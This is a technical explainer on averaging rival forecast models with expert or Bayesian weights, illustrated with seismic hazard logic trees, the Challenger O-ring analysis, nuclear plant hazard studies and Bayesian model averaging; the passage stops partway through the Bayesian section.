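# Combining rival forecast models with expert-assigned weights, in hazard assessment and in AI forecasting

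## What it means to average rival forecast models

Forecasters often have more than one model. Seismologists have several formulas for how hard the ground will shake in an earthquake, epidemiologists run several simulations of the same outbreak, and people who forecast AI progress can fit several curves to the same few years of test results. These models may match past data about equally well and still produce different forecasts. A forecaster can use only the model that looks best, or take a weighted average of all the forecasts.

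Expert weights are weights set by human judgment, with no fixed rule for calculating them from data. Earthquake hazard assessment has relied on them for decades, including for nuclear power plants. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the older practice of averaging back at least to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the truth. They credit a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger with making it a research field.

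### Same past, different futures

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986 because a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Rubber O-rings sealed the rockets' joints, and the night before the launch, engineers worried about how the cold would affect the rings. The forecast for the launch was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F.

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, fitted six models to the records of those flights. Five of them let the chance of O-ring erosion depend on temperature, and over the range of temperatures at which shuttles had flown, their curves practically lie on top of one another. At 31°F they come apart. Their average estimates of the chance of erosion at a joint are 0.97, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.54. (The sixth model, with no temperature effect at all, gives 0.05, but it fits the flights badly.)

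Models with very different equations can agree closely where there are data and diverge where there are none, because a fit tests a model only against the data available. This is a particular problem for hazard forecasters, who have the least data on the events they care about most. Bradley, Bora and colleagues (2024), in *The Ground-Motion Characterization Model*, built the shaking component of New Zealand's national hazard model from a database of 32,349 recordings of 5,067 earthquakes. Few of those recordings were made within 50 kilometres of an earthquake above magnitude 6, though such nearby, large earthquakes pose most of the danger to New Zealand's cities. Bradley and colleagues therefore used the fit to local data mainly to decide which models to include at all.

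Picking one model under these conditions hides the uncertainty about which model is right. An earlier analysis of the Challenger data used a single curve and put the chance of erosion at 31°F between 0.5 and 1 with 90% probability. That range allows for error in the curve's parameters but not for having chosen the wrong curve. Using all six models, Draper got a range from 0.33 to 1. Either range was a reason not to launch, but the single-curve analysis understated the uncertainty. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, a comparison of epidemic models, found a larger gap, with the spread of a typical single model's projections less than half that of all the models together.

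### Chance and ignorance

A ground-motion model is a formula that takes an earthquake's size, its distance from a site and other features, and returns a distribution of shaking at that site. The spread of that distribution is aleatory variability, the randomness that the model assigns to the process itself. Doubt about whether the formula and its parameter values are right is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge.

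Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, use a thought experiment to distinguish epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. Suppose seismologists had thousands of years of earthquake records and shaking measurements for one site. Their epistemic uncertainty would fall to almost nothing, but they still could not predict how strong next year's worst shaking would be.

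The border between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the modeller, and Budnitz and colleagues call it "somewhat arbitrary". Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. If a site's soil always amplifies shaking, a model fitted to pooled data from many places counts that amplification as random scatter. *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (2021) develops the alternative of giving the site its own term. This reduces the scatter, but nobody may yet have measured the term's value. Some of the aleatory uncertainty has then become epistemic, although the ground is the same.

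For a single bet, only the overall probability matters, not whether the uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic. A panel that reviewed the work of Budnitz and colleagues stressed this point in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*. The uncertainty about a coin flip is aleatory before the flip and epistemic afterward, while the coin is still covered, but that is no reason to change a bet. The distinction starts to matter when the decision maker may learn something later, as in the shaking example below.

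### The mixture and its variance

Suppose model k gives the outcome y a probability pₖ(y) and has weight wₖ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. The mixture, or linear pool, is

p(y) = Σ wₖ pₖ(y)

It is the distribution one would get by drawing a model at random, with chances equal to the weights, and then drawing an outcome from that model. If model k has mean μₖ and variance σₖ², the mean of the mixture is μ = Σ wₖμₖ, and its variance is

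σ² = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The left-hand sum is the average spread within the models. The right-hand sum is the spread between them, which is zero only if all their means are equal. A forecaster who chooses one model treats the spread between models as zero even if their means differ.

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one model predicts about 100 cases of a disease, with a standard deviation of 10, and another predicts about 120, with a standard deviation of 5. An equally weighted mixture of the two has a mean of 110 and two humps, one near each prediction. The within-model part of its variance is 62.5 and the between-model part is 100, so most of the uncertainty comes from the disagreement between the models. Howerton and colleagues contrast the mixture with averaging the quantiles,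 the values that each model places at a given percentile, which produces a single hump at 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5. Quantile averaging makes sense if the models are noisy estimates of one underlying distribution. If they are rival accounts, one of which may be right, the mixture is the better summary, because 110 could be less likely than either model's prediction.

In the Challenger case, the variance of the erosion probability at 31°F was 0.0473 for the six models together, more than double the 0.0227 for the single curve. Draper attributes 0.0135 of the total to differences between the models. The rest comes from uncertainty within the individual models, and over a third of that comes from one lightly weighted curve whose estimate at that temperature is very uncertain. Averaging can therefore widen a forecast in two ways, by adding disagreement between models and by including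 a model whose estimate is more uncertain than the favoured model's.

A theorem in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that linear pooling tends to increase spread. This helps when the individual forecasts are too narrow, as they often are. But Wang and colleagues point out that if each forecast already has the right width, the pool can be too wide.

Averaging also doesn't help when all the models miss in the same direction. A model or scenario that nobody includes has a weight of zero, however the others are weighted. In 1980 a working group at Stanford University ran ten econometric models of the oil price. Under the group's reference scenario, their equal-weight average for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, with 90% limits of $27 and $51 across the models. The actual price was about $13. Draper later added the group's eleven other scenarios and an allowance for each model's own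 error, which widened the 90% range to $20–92. Even then, $13 was just below the distribution's 1st percentile. He chose the scenario weights himself, years after the event, though he reports that other choices gave similar results.

### Two models of damaging shaking

Suppose a town has two models of its earthquake hazard. The high-rate model puts the annual probability of damaging shaking at 1 in 1,000, and the low-rate model puts it at 1 in 10,000. A century of records contains no damaging shaking. If the years are independent, the probability of such a century is 90% under the high-rate model and 99% under the low-rate model, so the record only slightly favors the low-rate model.

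Experts give the high-rate model a weight of 0.3 and the low-rate model 0.7. The mixture is

0.3 × 0.001 + 0.7 × 0.0001 = 0.00037

or about 1 in 2,700 a year. The high-rate model supplies 0.0003 of the 0.00037, which is 81%, although the experts think it the less credible of the two. This is typical of rare dangers: the most alarming model with a non-trivial weight tends to dominate the average.

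| Weight on the high-rate model | Annual probability | About 1 in | Share from the high-rate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000109 | 9,200 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.00019 | 5,300 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 0.00037 | 2,700 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.00055 | 1,800 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 0.00073 | 1,400 | 96% |

Lowering the high-rate model's weight from 0.3 to 0.1 nearly halves the hazard. The low-rate model's exact probability matters much less. If it were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the mixture would fall only from 0.00037 to about 0.00031. The weights should be applied to the probabilities. Averaging the "1 in" figures, 1,000 and 10,000, with the same weights gives 1 in 7,300, which understates the hazard because the mixture probability of 0.00037 is about 1 in 2,700.

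The variance formula is not much use here. The two models disagree tenfold about the rate, yet the between-model part is less than 0.05% of the total variance, because whether one rare event happens in one year is almost entirely a matter of chance under either model. To see the disagreement, one has to compare the two annual probabilities.

Later research can change the mean hazard enough to reverse a decision. Suppose the regulator's limit for a new plant is 1 in 2,000. The plant passes with a mean hazard of 1 in 2,700. But if later research showed that the high-rate model was right, the estimate would rise to 1 in 1,000, and the owner would face an expensive retrofit. The experts' weights imply a 30% chance that this model is right. The National Academies panel concluded that the mean hazard is enough for a decision if it will remain stable over the life of the project, and that otherwise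 the decision should take its possible changes into account.

### Scoring a probability forecast

Comparing models by their forecasts requires a score for probabilities, such as the log score. This is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, and higher is better. The log score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they really hold. Some papers, including *Mixture Distributions for Probabilistic Forecasts of Disease Outbreaks* (Wadsworth, Niemi and Reich, 2023), reverse the sign so that lower is better.

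In the town with two models, the low-rate model gains 0.0009 in log score (using natural logarithms) over the high-rate model each quiet year, while the high-rate model gains 2.3 in a year with damaging shaking. About 2,600 quiet years would offset one damaging year, so scores based on short records of rare events can depend on a single observation.

The mixture's probability for any outcome is at least wₖ times model k's, so its log score can never be more than −log wₖ below that model's. If the high-rate model has a weight of 0.3, the mixture's log score for the joint forecast of a whole record can be at most 1.2 below that model's, however long the record is.

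### Where the weights come from

The formula works with any weights, and there are four main ways to get them. They answer different questions.

- Expert judgment, which earthquake analysts write on the branches of a diagram called a logic tree, answers how far informed people trust each model for the forecast at hand, counting evidence that is not in the dataset.
- Bayes' theorem answers how probable each model is, given its prior weight and the data, if one of the models in the set is true.
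- Predictive performance, as in the method called stacking, answers which blend of the models would have best predicted data held out from fitting.
- Equal weights answer what the forecast would be if one had no dependable grounds for preferring any model.

In *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, Xing and Morrow (2024) see a need for expert judgment where data are sparse or do not apply to the question. The town's quiet century fits that description fairly well. But the four answers may differ even where data are plentiful. A model that everyone knows to be false can still receive a large predictive weight, because its errors offset the other models' errors.

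### Weights on models and weights on experts

The same formula can also average forecasts from people. In *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012), each expert states probabilities for the outcomes, and a decision maker averages them with a weight for each expert. These weights reflect trust in a person's judgment rather than in a model's formula. The evidence for the weights also differs. Analysts can check a ground-motion model against recordings of earthquakes, and an expert against questions whose answers are known.

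Many studies weight the experts as well as the models. If expert j has weight vⱼ and gives model k a weight of wⱼₖ, then model k's overall weight is Σ vⱼwⱼₖ. Suppose that in the town one expert gives the high-rate model 0.5 and another gives it 0.1. Weighting the experts equally gives that model 0.3, as in the example. If the second expert counts three times as much as the first, the model's weight falls to 0.2 and the hazard becomes about 1 in 3,600, even though each expert's weights for the models are unchanged.

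The combined hazard also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. Two experts who both said 0.3 would have produced the same hazard as the pair who said 0.5 and 0.1. In New Zealand, the experts could weight four models of subduction earthquakes (those where one tectonic plate dives beneath another) unequally, but the combined weights were still close to 0.25 each. Bradley and colleagues think this is probably because many experts proposed equal weights, but strong and opposed opinions could have averaged out to similar figures. The National Academies panel suggested showing the decision maker the mean hazard under each expert's own weights as well as the combined one. For the town, that would mean reporting 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 5,300 alongside the combined 1 in 2,700.

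## Expert weights as degrees of belief: the logic tree in earthquake hazard

In 1886 an earthquake of about magnitude 7 struck Charleston, South Carolina, in a region where large earthquakes are very rare. A century later, the owners of nuclear power plants in the eastern United States had to estimate how likely a similar earthquake was near each plant, including in places with no record of one. They could not get this from the catalogue of past earthquakes, because small earthquakes occur all over the region and many faults and buried structures could produce the next large one.

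*Using expert opinion for assessing seismic hazard in low-seismicity areas* (McGuire, 1994) uses this example to argue for expert weights. Robin McGuire was responsible for developing the method that the plant owners' study used. He argues that when observations cannot show which model is right, analysts have to use judgment, and that they should define it and write it down. Owners and regulators must still decide which plants to strengthen, and they can err by leaving a plant vulnerable or by paying for protection against very improbable events. Written weights also show which gaps in knowledge cause the most uncertainty, and so where more research would help.

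Analysts who decline to set weights still make a judgment, since choosing one model amounts to giving it a weight of one. Early US licensing of nuclear plants worked much like that. Engineers designed each plant for the largest earthquake they considered credible and relied on "conservatism" to cover the rest. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recalls in its 2012 guidance on hazard studies that nobody could measure this conservatism, because nobody had quantified the uncertainty. Unwritten judgment had left the plants with very unequal margins. When later probabilistic studies estimated how often shaking would exceed each plant's design level, the median estimates differed by a factor of nearly 100 between plants.

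In the plant owners' study, teams of earth scientists wrote down their judgments in enough detail for an outsider to see where the teams disagree. They estimated the probability that each fault or other structure could produce earthquakes. To do this, they drew up tables that gave a probability for every combination of characteristics, such as whether earthquakes had occurred near the structure, whether it reached deep into the crust and whether its orientation made slip easy. For a deep, favourably oriented structure with no earthquakes near it, one team's table gives 0.06 and another's gives between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on further details.

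### From branches to hazard curves

Seismologists organise such judgments in a logic tree. They list the questions that affect the hazard and on which informed people disagree. For each question, they draw one branch per answer and give the branches weights that add up to one. Source models, which describe where earthquakes can start, how large they can be and how often they happen, usually come first, followed by ground-motion models.

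A path through the tree takes one answer to every question, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. Later weights can depend on earlier answers. Each path is a complete model, so analysts can calculate a hazard curve from it, which gives the annual rate at which shaking at the site exceeds each level x. For path b the curve is

λ_b(x) = Σᵢ νᵢ Pᵢ(shaking > x)

Here νᵢ is the annual rate of earthquakes of type i (a given size and location), and Pᵢ is the probability that such an earthquake shakes the site harder than x. The sum includes aleatory variability, while epistemic uncertainty appears as differences between the paths' curves.

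Suppose a site has one dangerous fault, which produces a large earthquake every 500 years on average under one source model and every 2,500 years under another. Experts give these models weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Under a "strong" ground-motion model, with a weight of 0.4, such an earthquake has a 50% chance of shaking the site above 0.2 g and a 20% chance of shaking it above 0.4 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Under a "weak" model, with a weight of 0.6, the chances are 20% and 2%.

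| Path | Weight | Annual rate above 0.2 g | Annual rate above 0.4 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 500 years, strong | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Every 500 years, weak | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.0004 | 0.00004 |
| Every 2,500 years, strong | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.0002 | 0.00008 |
| Every 2,500 years, weak | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.00008 | 0.000008 |
| Weighted mean | | 0.00028 | 0.000081 |
| Weighted median | | 0.0002 | 0.00004 |

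The weighted mean is the rate under the mixture of all four paths. The median is the rate of the path at which the weights, added in order from the lowest rate to the highest, reach one half. That order can change with the level of shaking. The median comes from the third path at 0.2 g and from the second at 0.4 g, so the median curve is not the curve of any single path.

### California's published weights

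Logic trees used in practice are much larger. The US Geological Survey's 2014 hazard model for California takes its earthquake sources from the third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3). *Deaggregation of Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard* (Powers, Shome and Petersen, 2017) lists the weights that the UCERF3 working group chose and explains why it chose them.

| Question | Answers and weights | Main reason |
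|---|---|---|
| Shape of faults at depth | Two fault models, 0.5 each | Evidence is ambiguous |
| How fast faults slip | Geologic 0.3, Zeng 0.3, NeoKinema 0.3, average block model 0.1 | More trust in geology than in newer methods based on satellite positioning |
| Magnitude of a given rupture | Five formulas, 0.2 each | Data favour none of them |
| Slip along a rupture | Tapered 0.5, uniform 0.5 | Observations may favour tapering, but it adds many small earthquakes to the model |
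| Earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more per year | 6.5 (0.1), 7.9 (0.6), 9.6 (0.3) | Prehistoric evidence suggests that large earthquakes were more frequent before 1850 |
| Largest magnitude off the modelled faults | 7.3 (0.1), 7.6 (0.8), 7.9 (0.1) | An earthquake of magnitude 7.2 in 2010 was not strictly on a mapped fault |
| Where off-fault earthquakes occur | Two smoothing methods, 0.5 each | Unclear which is better for large earthquakes |

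Multiplying the numbers of answers gives 2 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 source models. The highest weight is only 0.0036, shared by 120 models. Five ground-motion models, each with three versions, bring the total to 21,600 paths.

The working group's reasons show that it used evidence in ways a fixed rule would struggle to copy. One of the smoothing methods had done well in tests at forecasting earthquakes of about magnitude 4 to 5, but the group gave it only half the weight because the hazard depends mostly on much larger earthquakes. The group first gave the average block model a weight of 0.2, then cut it to 0.1 after it produced what Powers and colleagues call "alarmingly high slip rates" on some faults. To keep the balance between geological and satellite-based models, it then raised NeoKinema from 0.2 to 0.3. Raising NeoKinema's weight because a different model had done badly makes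 sense only if the group trusted its split between the two families more than its split within them.

Many of these choices barely change the hazard estimate. Powers and colleagues ranked the questions by their effect on hazard at 40 sites and found that the largest magnitude off the modelled faults had little influence, while the ground-motion branches had a great deal. In downtown Los Angeles, the most influential branches were the three versions of each ground-motion model. The Geological Survey had added these versions because few recordings exist of large earthquakes at short distances. It assumed an uncertainty of 50% for earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more within 10 kilometres, and gave the middle version a weight of 0.63 and the higher and lower ones 0.185 each. The added versions allowed for error that the five ground-motion models might share, since all five came from the same database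 and their agreement was weak evidence about what that database lacked.

### Two studies of the same power plants

In the 1980s, two large studies of the eastern United States showed how much the result can depend on how analysts collect expert judgments. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the nuclear regulator. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, ran the other, which is the plant owners' study that McGuire describes. Both studies covered the same 56 plant sites.

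Livermore questioned its experts individually, kept their answers anonymous and left little room for discussion between them. Five of its experts dealt with ground motion. EPRI put its experts on earthquake sources into teams, each with at least one seismologist, one geologist and one geophysicist, and gave every team the same data. The teams met at seven two-day workshops, and each team had to agree on a single set of interpretations. For ground motion, EPRI's own analysts chose and weighted three models.

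Budnitz and colleagues report that the two studies' mean hazard curves differed significantly at most sites, while the medians were much closer. Extreme branches can produce this pattern because they shift a mean much more than a median. One of Livermore's ground-motion experts had given assessments far outside the range of the other four, and the NRC describes the effect on the results as "large and significant".

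A single high estimate can dominate the mean. If four experts put the hazard at 1 in 10,000 a year and a fifth puts it at 1 in 100, their equal-weight mean is about 1 in 480, while the median is 1 in 10,000. The fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of the mean.

But the way Livermore's experts on earthquake rates stated their uncertainty was another important cause of its high means. Seismologists usually describe the number N of earthquakes per year at or above magnitude M by the formula log₁₀ N = a − bM. The values of a and b depend on each other, because together they have to reproduce the recorded earthquakes, but Livermore's inputs did not include this dependence.

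Suppose a region has had one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years. Both a = 3, b = 1 and a = 2.2, b = 0.8 fit this rate. The first pair implies an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more every 10,000 years, and the second implies one every 2,500. A computer that draws a and b separately will also combine a = 3 with b = 0.8. That combination implies an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more every 400 years, but it also implies six of magnitude 4 or more per decade, which contradicts the record. The average rate of magnitude 7 or more earthquakes over all four combinations is three times the average over the two that fit.

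The outlying expert therefore explains only part of the disagreement. Livermore later changed how it combined its experts' ground-motion estimates, and the regulator updated the earthquake rates. The laboratory's mean hazard still stayed above EPRI's at annual rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the range that usually contributes most to a nuclear plant's seismic risk. Budnitz and colleagues wrote that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged.

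### Rules for experts

In 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its 1997 report, by Budnitz and colleagues, concluded that hazard studies differed mainly because of their procedures and less because of the earth science. Much of its guidance is therefore about how experts should work together.

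The committee separated roles that earlier studies had mixed. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator considers all the credible models, including those of rivals, and judges how well the evidence supports each. An integrator builds the weighted distribution that goes into the hazard calculation. In the most elaborate type of study, each expert first gives a personal evaluation, then estimates the distribution that the wider technical community would produce if all its members had seen the same data and joined the same discussions.

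The committee wanted experts to agree on a distribution that represented the whole range of informed views, but did not expect them to agree on one model. It had some evidence that agreeing on a distribution was easier. At its own ground-motion workshops, experts still disagreed after long discussion about which model they would use if they could use only one, but they assigned remarkably similar weights to the full range of models.

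Equal weights for the experts themselves were acceptable only if the experts were equally credible, depended on shared data and models to the same degree, and formed an unbiased sample of their community. The report describes an expert who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the highest on the Mercalli scale, could occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this opinion a weight of one fifth. The committee suggested that if only one expert in a hundred held it, its weight should be nearer one hundredth.

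This stops one person from dominating the mean. It also ties a model's weight to its number of supporters, even though a small minority can be right. Later guidance moved away from counting supporters and now requires a view to be justified by its technical basis. The NRC found that some readers took the phrase "informed technical community" as an instruction to conduct a poll, and in 2012 it proposed replacing the phrase with "technically defensible interpretations".

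The current version is the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2213), published in 2018. Every study needs defined roles, an evaluation of all relevant data and models, an integration of the results, full documentation and independent reviewers who follow the work as it proceeds. The guidelines describe four levels of study. In a Level 3 study, a common choice for nuclear sites, one team does both the evaluation and the integration. It holds three workshops, the first on the available data, the second on competing models and the third on what its preliminary weights imply for the hazard.

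The finished distribution should capture the "center, body, and range" of the defensible interpretations. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the span between its lower and upper limits. For the largest magnitude away from California's modelled faults, the center would be 7.6, the body would be the weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the range would be 7.3 to 7.9.

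Experts must not give a small weight to a model they consider indefensible just to look inclusive. This matters because even a tiny weight on a model that predicts a very high hazard can noticeably raise the mean, as in the town with two models. But the guidelines also warn that people tend to make their distributions too narrow, and that published models may not cover all the possibilities.

Experts who see an early hazard estimate may adjust their weights to keep the result close to it, or to a figure from an older study of the same site. In its guidelines, the NRC suggests countering this bias by dividing the shaking levels in early results by a reference value. Experts can then see which branches matter without seeing whether the site looks safe.

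The guidelines acknowledge that no quantitative test can show that a study has captured the center, body and range. Assurance comes instead from the procedure and the reviewers' approval of it. A study can therefore follow every rule and still have poor weights, though its documentation lets others look for the errors.

Nagra's *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (2004) applied the SSHAC process to four sites. It published each ground-motion expert's assessments under that expert's name, whereas Livermore had kept its experts anonymous. The mean hazard was higher than in studies from about 15 years earlier, and the sponsor blamed the SSHAC process for letting uncertainties accumulate without limit. According to the NRC, a detailed check by Nagra found that most of the increase arose because the older studies had mishandled aleatory variability and contained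 a calculation error. One of the project's panels had to use judgment to estimate the properties of the ground beneath the plants, and the NRC concluded that the money would probably have been better spent measuring them.

### Getting weights out of people

Weights most often come from a group that discusses the models until it agrees on numbers. EPRI required agreement within each team but not between teams. McGuire reports that the requirement made team members examine one another's conjectures and feel committed to the result. Budnitz and colleagues warn that an apparent consensus may reflect negotiation and strong personalities.

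Even a single expert can find it hard to weight many models at once. In *The Quantification of Consistent Subjective Logic Tree Branch Weights for PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), Runge and Scherbaum (2012) describe pruning bias, in which people start from equal weights and adjust them according to their beliefs, so each model gets less weight the more branches there are. Suppose a tree has two models and someone splits one of them into three slightly different versions. A person who starts from equal weights will now give those three versions a combined starting weight of three quarters, up from one half for the original model, although the evidence has not changed.

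To remedy this, they ask the expert for relative weights within small subsets of the models, such as pairs. A computer picks the subset expected to be most informative, then searches for the complete set of weights that best fits all the answers. Suppose an expert thinks model A is twice as credible as B, and B twice as credible as C, but A only three times as credible as C. The first two answers imply that A is four times as credible as C, which conflicts with the third. A least-squares fit to the logarithms of the ratios gives weights of about 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. The analyst can use the amount of conflict to judge how much confidence to place in the weights.

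An earlier version of this work used imaginary bets. In *Quantification of Expert Knowledge for PSHA Using Graphical Tools*, Runge, Scherbaum and Riggelsen ask the expert to suppose that tomorrow someone will reveal which model should be used. The expert can bet on one model or on a draw from an urn with known odds. An expert who would rather bet on the model than on an urn with a 20% chance of winning gives that model a weight above 0.2, and changing the odds narrows down the weight. The bets give "degree of belief" a definite meaning, but nobody can ever settle them. Runge and colleagues also listed trials with experts as future work.

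For Australia's 2018 national hazard assessment, 17 experts met at two workshops in March 2017 to weight 16 source models and up to 20 ground-motion models, according to Griffin, Gerstenberger and colleagues. The experts also answered calibration questions, which tested their knowledge of the subject and how well they judged the limits of that knowledge. The organisers used the results to weight the experts under Roger Cooke's "Classical Model".

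In the standard form of Cooke's method, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for a series of quantities whose true values the analyst knows. With 20 quantities, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. A calibration score measures how closely the results match this pattern. An information score rewards narrow ranges, since very wide ranges are likely to contain the true value whatever the expert knows. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a threshold can receive no weight.

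The test gives a documented reason for trusting some experts more than others, whereas the SSHAC approach relies on careful selection and discussion to make equal weights fair. But the test covers only questions with available answers, and an expert who judges those well may still be a poor judge of which source model best describes the next thousand years of earthquakes in Australia.

The methods also differ in what the expert judges. In Australia the weight expressed belief that a model was the "true" one, while the imaginary bets are on which model "should be used". An expert who thinks every available model is false could still place those bets.

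### Mean or fractile

A logic tree produces many hazard curves, but an engineer usually needs one level of shaking to design for. The engineer can use the weighted mean curve or a fractile, such as the median or the 85th percentile. The choice can matter a lot. For one plant in Georgia, the annual probability of exceeding typical design levels was about ten times higher on EPRI's 85th percentile curve than on its 15th.

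In 1994 McGuire opposed using a single overall mean for decisions, because later research could change the estimate. In a 2005 debate in the journal *Earthquake Spectra*, Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer favoured fractiles, while McGuire, now writing with Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro, argued for the mean. Roger Musson also argued against fractiles.

The mean has a simple justification if the weights are probabilities, though critics of the logic tree dispute that they are. Suppose damaging shaking would cost L. The expected annual loss under any one path is L times that path's rate, so the expected annual loss over the whole tree is L times the mean rate. No fractile has this property in general.

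Fractiles also depend on the partly arbitrary division between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. If analysts merge several ground-motion branches into one model with wider scatter, the mean hazard can stay the same while the fractiles move closer together. If they merged every branch, only one hazard curve would remain, and all the fractiles would equal the mean.

However, an unlikely path can dominate the mean, as the high-rate model did in the town. In the four-path example, the path with a weight of 0.12 supplies 59% of the mean rate at 0.4 g. The mean is slightly above the 85th percentile at 0.4 g but below it at 0.2 g, so an engineer who uses the mean becomes more cautious at stronger shaking without deciding to. A fractile keeps the level of caution fixed and visible. It is also less sensitive to a single extreme expert, which helps explain why the Livermore and EPRI medians were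 closer together than their means.

The median and the 85th percentile at 0.4 g would not change if the most dangerous of the four paths had a rate ten times higher, but the expected loss would be more than six times as large. A designer who thinks that path is a real possibility has reason to care about the difference. If the designer thinks the path is there only because of a careless weight, it would be better to correct the weight than to choose a statistic that limits its effect.

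Budnitz and colleagues recommended publishing the mean and the 5th, 15th, 50th, 85th and 95th percentiles, but the US Geological Survey typically publishes only the mean. Powers and colleagues found that, for downtown Los Angeles, the estimate of peak shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years changed little between the 2008 and 2014 models. The spread across the 2014 model's 21,600 paths was far larger than that change.

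## Weights calculated from data: Bayesian model averaging

In Bayesian model averaging (BMA), analysts choose the models and give each one a prior weight, perhaps with experts' help. Bayes' theorem then determines how the data change the weights, so experts do not set the final weights. Two analysts who start with the same models, priors and data must end with the same forecast.

### From prior weights to posterior weights

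Suppose model k has a prior weight πₖ, and the analyst then observes data y. The model's posterior weight is

wₖ = πₖmₖ / Σ πⱼmⱼ

Here mₖ is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gave to the data. A model with no unknown parameters gives the data a single probability. If a model has unknown parameters θ, the analyst averages over their prior distribution:

mₖ = ∫ p(y | θ, Mₖ) p(θ | Mₖ) dθ

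Each model therefore needs a prior weight for the model as a whole and a prior distribution for the parameters inside it. With two models, the formula reduces to

w₁/w₂ = (π₁/π₂) × (m₁/m₂)

The ratio m₁/m₂ is the Bayes factor. The combined forecast is the mixture of the models' forecasts, with posterior weights in place of expert weights.

In the town with two models of damaging shaking, suppose the experts gave the high-rate model a weight of 0.3 and the low-rate model 0.7 before anyone looked at the records. The quiet century had a probability of 90% under the high-rate model and 99% under the low-rate model, so it lowers the high-rate model's weight only to 0.28, and the hazard falls from 1 in 2,700 a year to 1 in 2,800. One year of damaging shaking in that century would have raised the weight to 0.80 and the hazard to about 1 in 1,200. BMA barely changes the experts' weights when a short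 record contains none of the events that matter.

### The case for a fixed rule

Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, recommend BMA as a coherent way to account for the uncertainty that analysts ignore when they pick one model. Because BMA is coherent, the order and timing of updates don't affect the final weights. An analyst who updates the town's weights every year ends the century with the same weights as one who updates once at the end. Experts who revise their weights by judgment have no such guarantee and can easily count the same evidence twice.

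The marginal likelihood is also a record of forecasting performance. By the rules of probability,

log mₖ = log pₖ(y₁) + log pₖ(y₂ | y₁) + log pₖ(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

Each term is the log score of a forecast that uses only the earlier observations. A model gains weight if its forecasts, starting from its prior, have scored better than its rivals' forecasts.

This gives BMA a penalty for flexibility. Suppose a coin comes up heads 60 times in 100 tosses. In one model the coin is fair. In a second, flexible model, the chance of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely beforehand. At its best-fitting value of 0.6, the flexible model gives this result a probability of 0.081, over seven times the fair model's 0.011. But the flexible model also includes values such as 0.1 and 0.9, which make 60 heads practically impossible. Averaged over all values, its probability is 0.0099,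 so the Bayes factor slightly favours the fair coin. With 70 heads, the Bayes factor would favour the flexible model by more than 400 to 1.

BMA also has the best average log score if one model on the list is true and the prior weights are the actual chances of each model being the true one. In their review of the method, Fragoso and Louzada (2015) credit a version of this result to a 1994 paper by David Madigan and Adrian Raftery. Under these conditions, the BMA mixture is the correct distribution for the next outcome, given what the forecaster knows. Since the log score is proper, no other forecast has a higher expected score. The true model would score better, but the forecaster doesn't know which model that is.

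In practice the gains can be modest. Hoeting and colleagues report that BMA improved predictions of new data in their examples, one of which sorted patients with a liver disease by their risk of dying. The death rate among patients classed as high-risk was 81% for BMA, 75% for a standard method of choosing one model and 72% for the single most probable model. In a comment published with the article, David Draper added standard errors of 5 or 6 percentage points to these rates and called the result "hardly a rousing victory for BMA". He expected that repeating the test on many random splits of the data would confirm an advantage, though not a large one in practical terms.

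### How fast the weights move

Suppose two models have equal prior weights and their log marginal likelihoods differ by 3. The posterior odds are then e³, or about 20 to 1, in favour of the model with the higher marginal likelihood. If more data favour the same model at the same rate, the log differences add, so the odds multiply.

| Amount of data | Difference in log marginal likelihood | Odds | Weights |
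|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 and 0.05 |
| Double | 6 | 400 to 1 | 0.998 and 0.002 |
| Triple | 9 | 8,100 to 1 | 0.9999 and 0.0001 |

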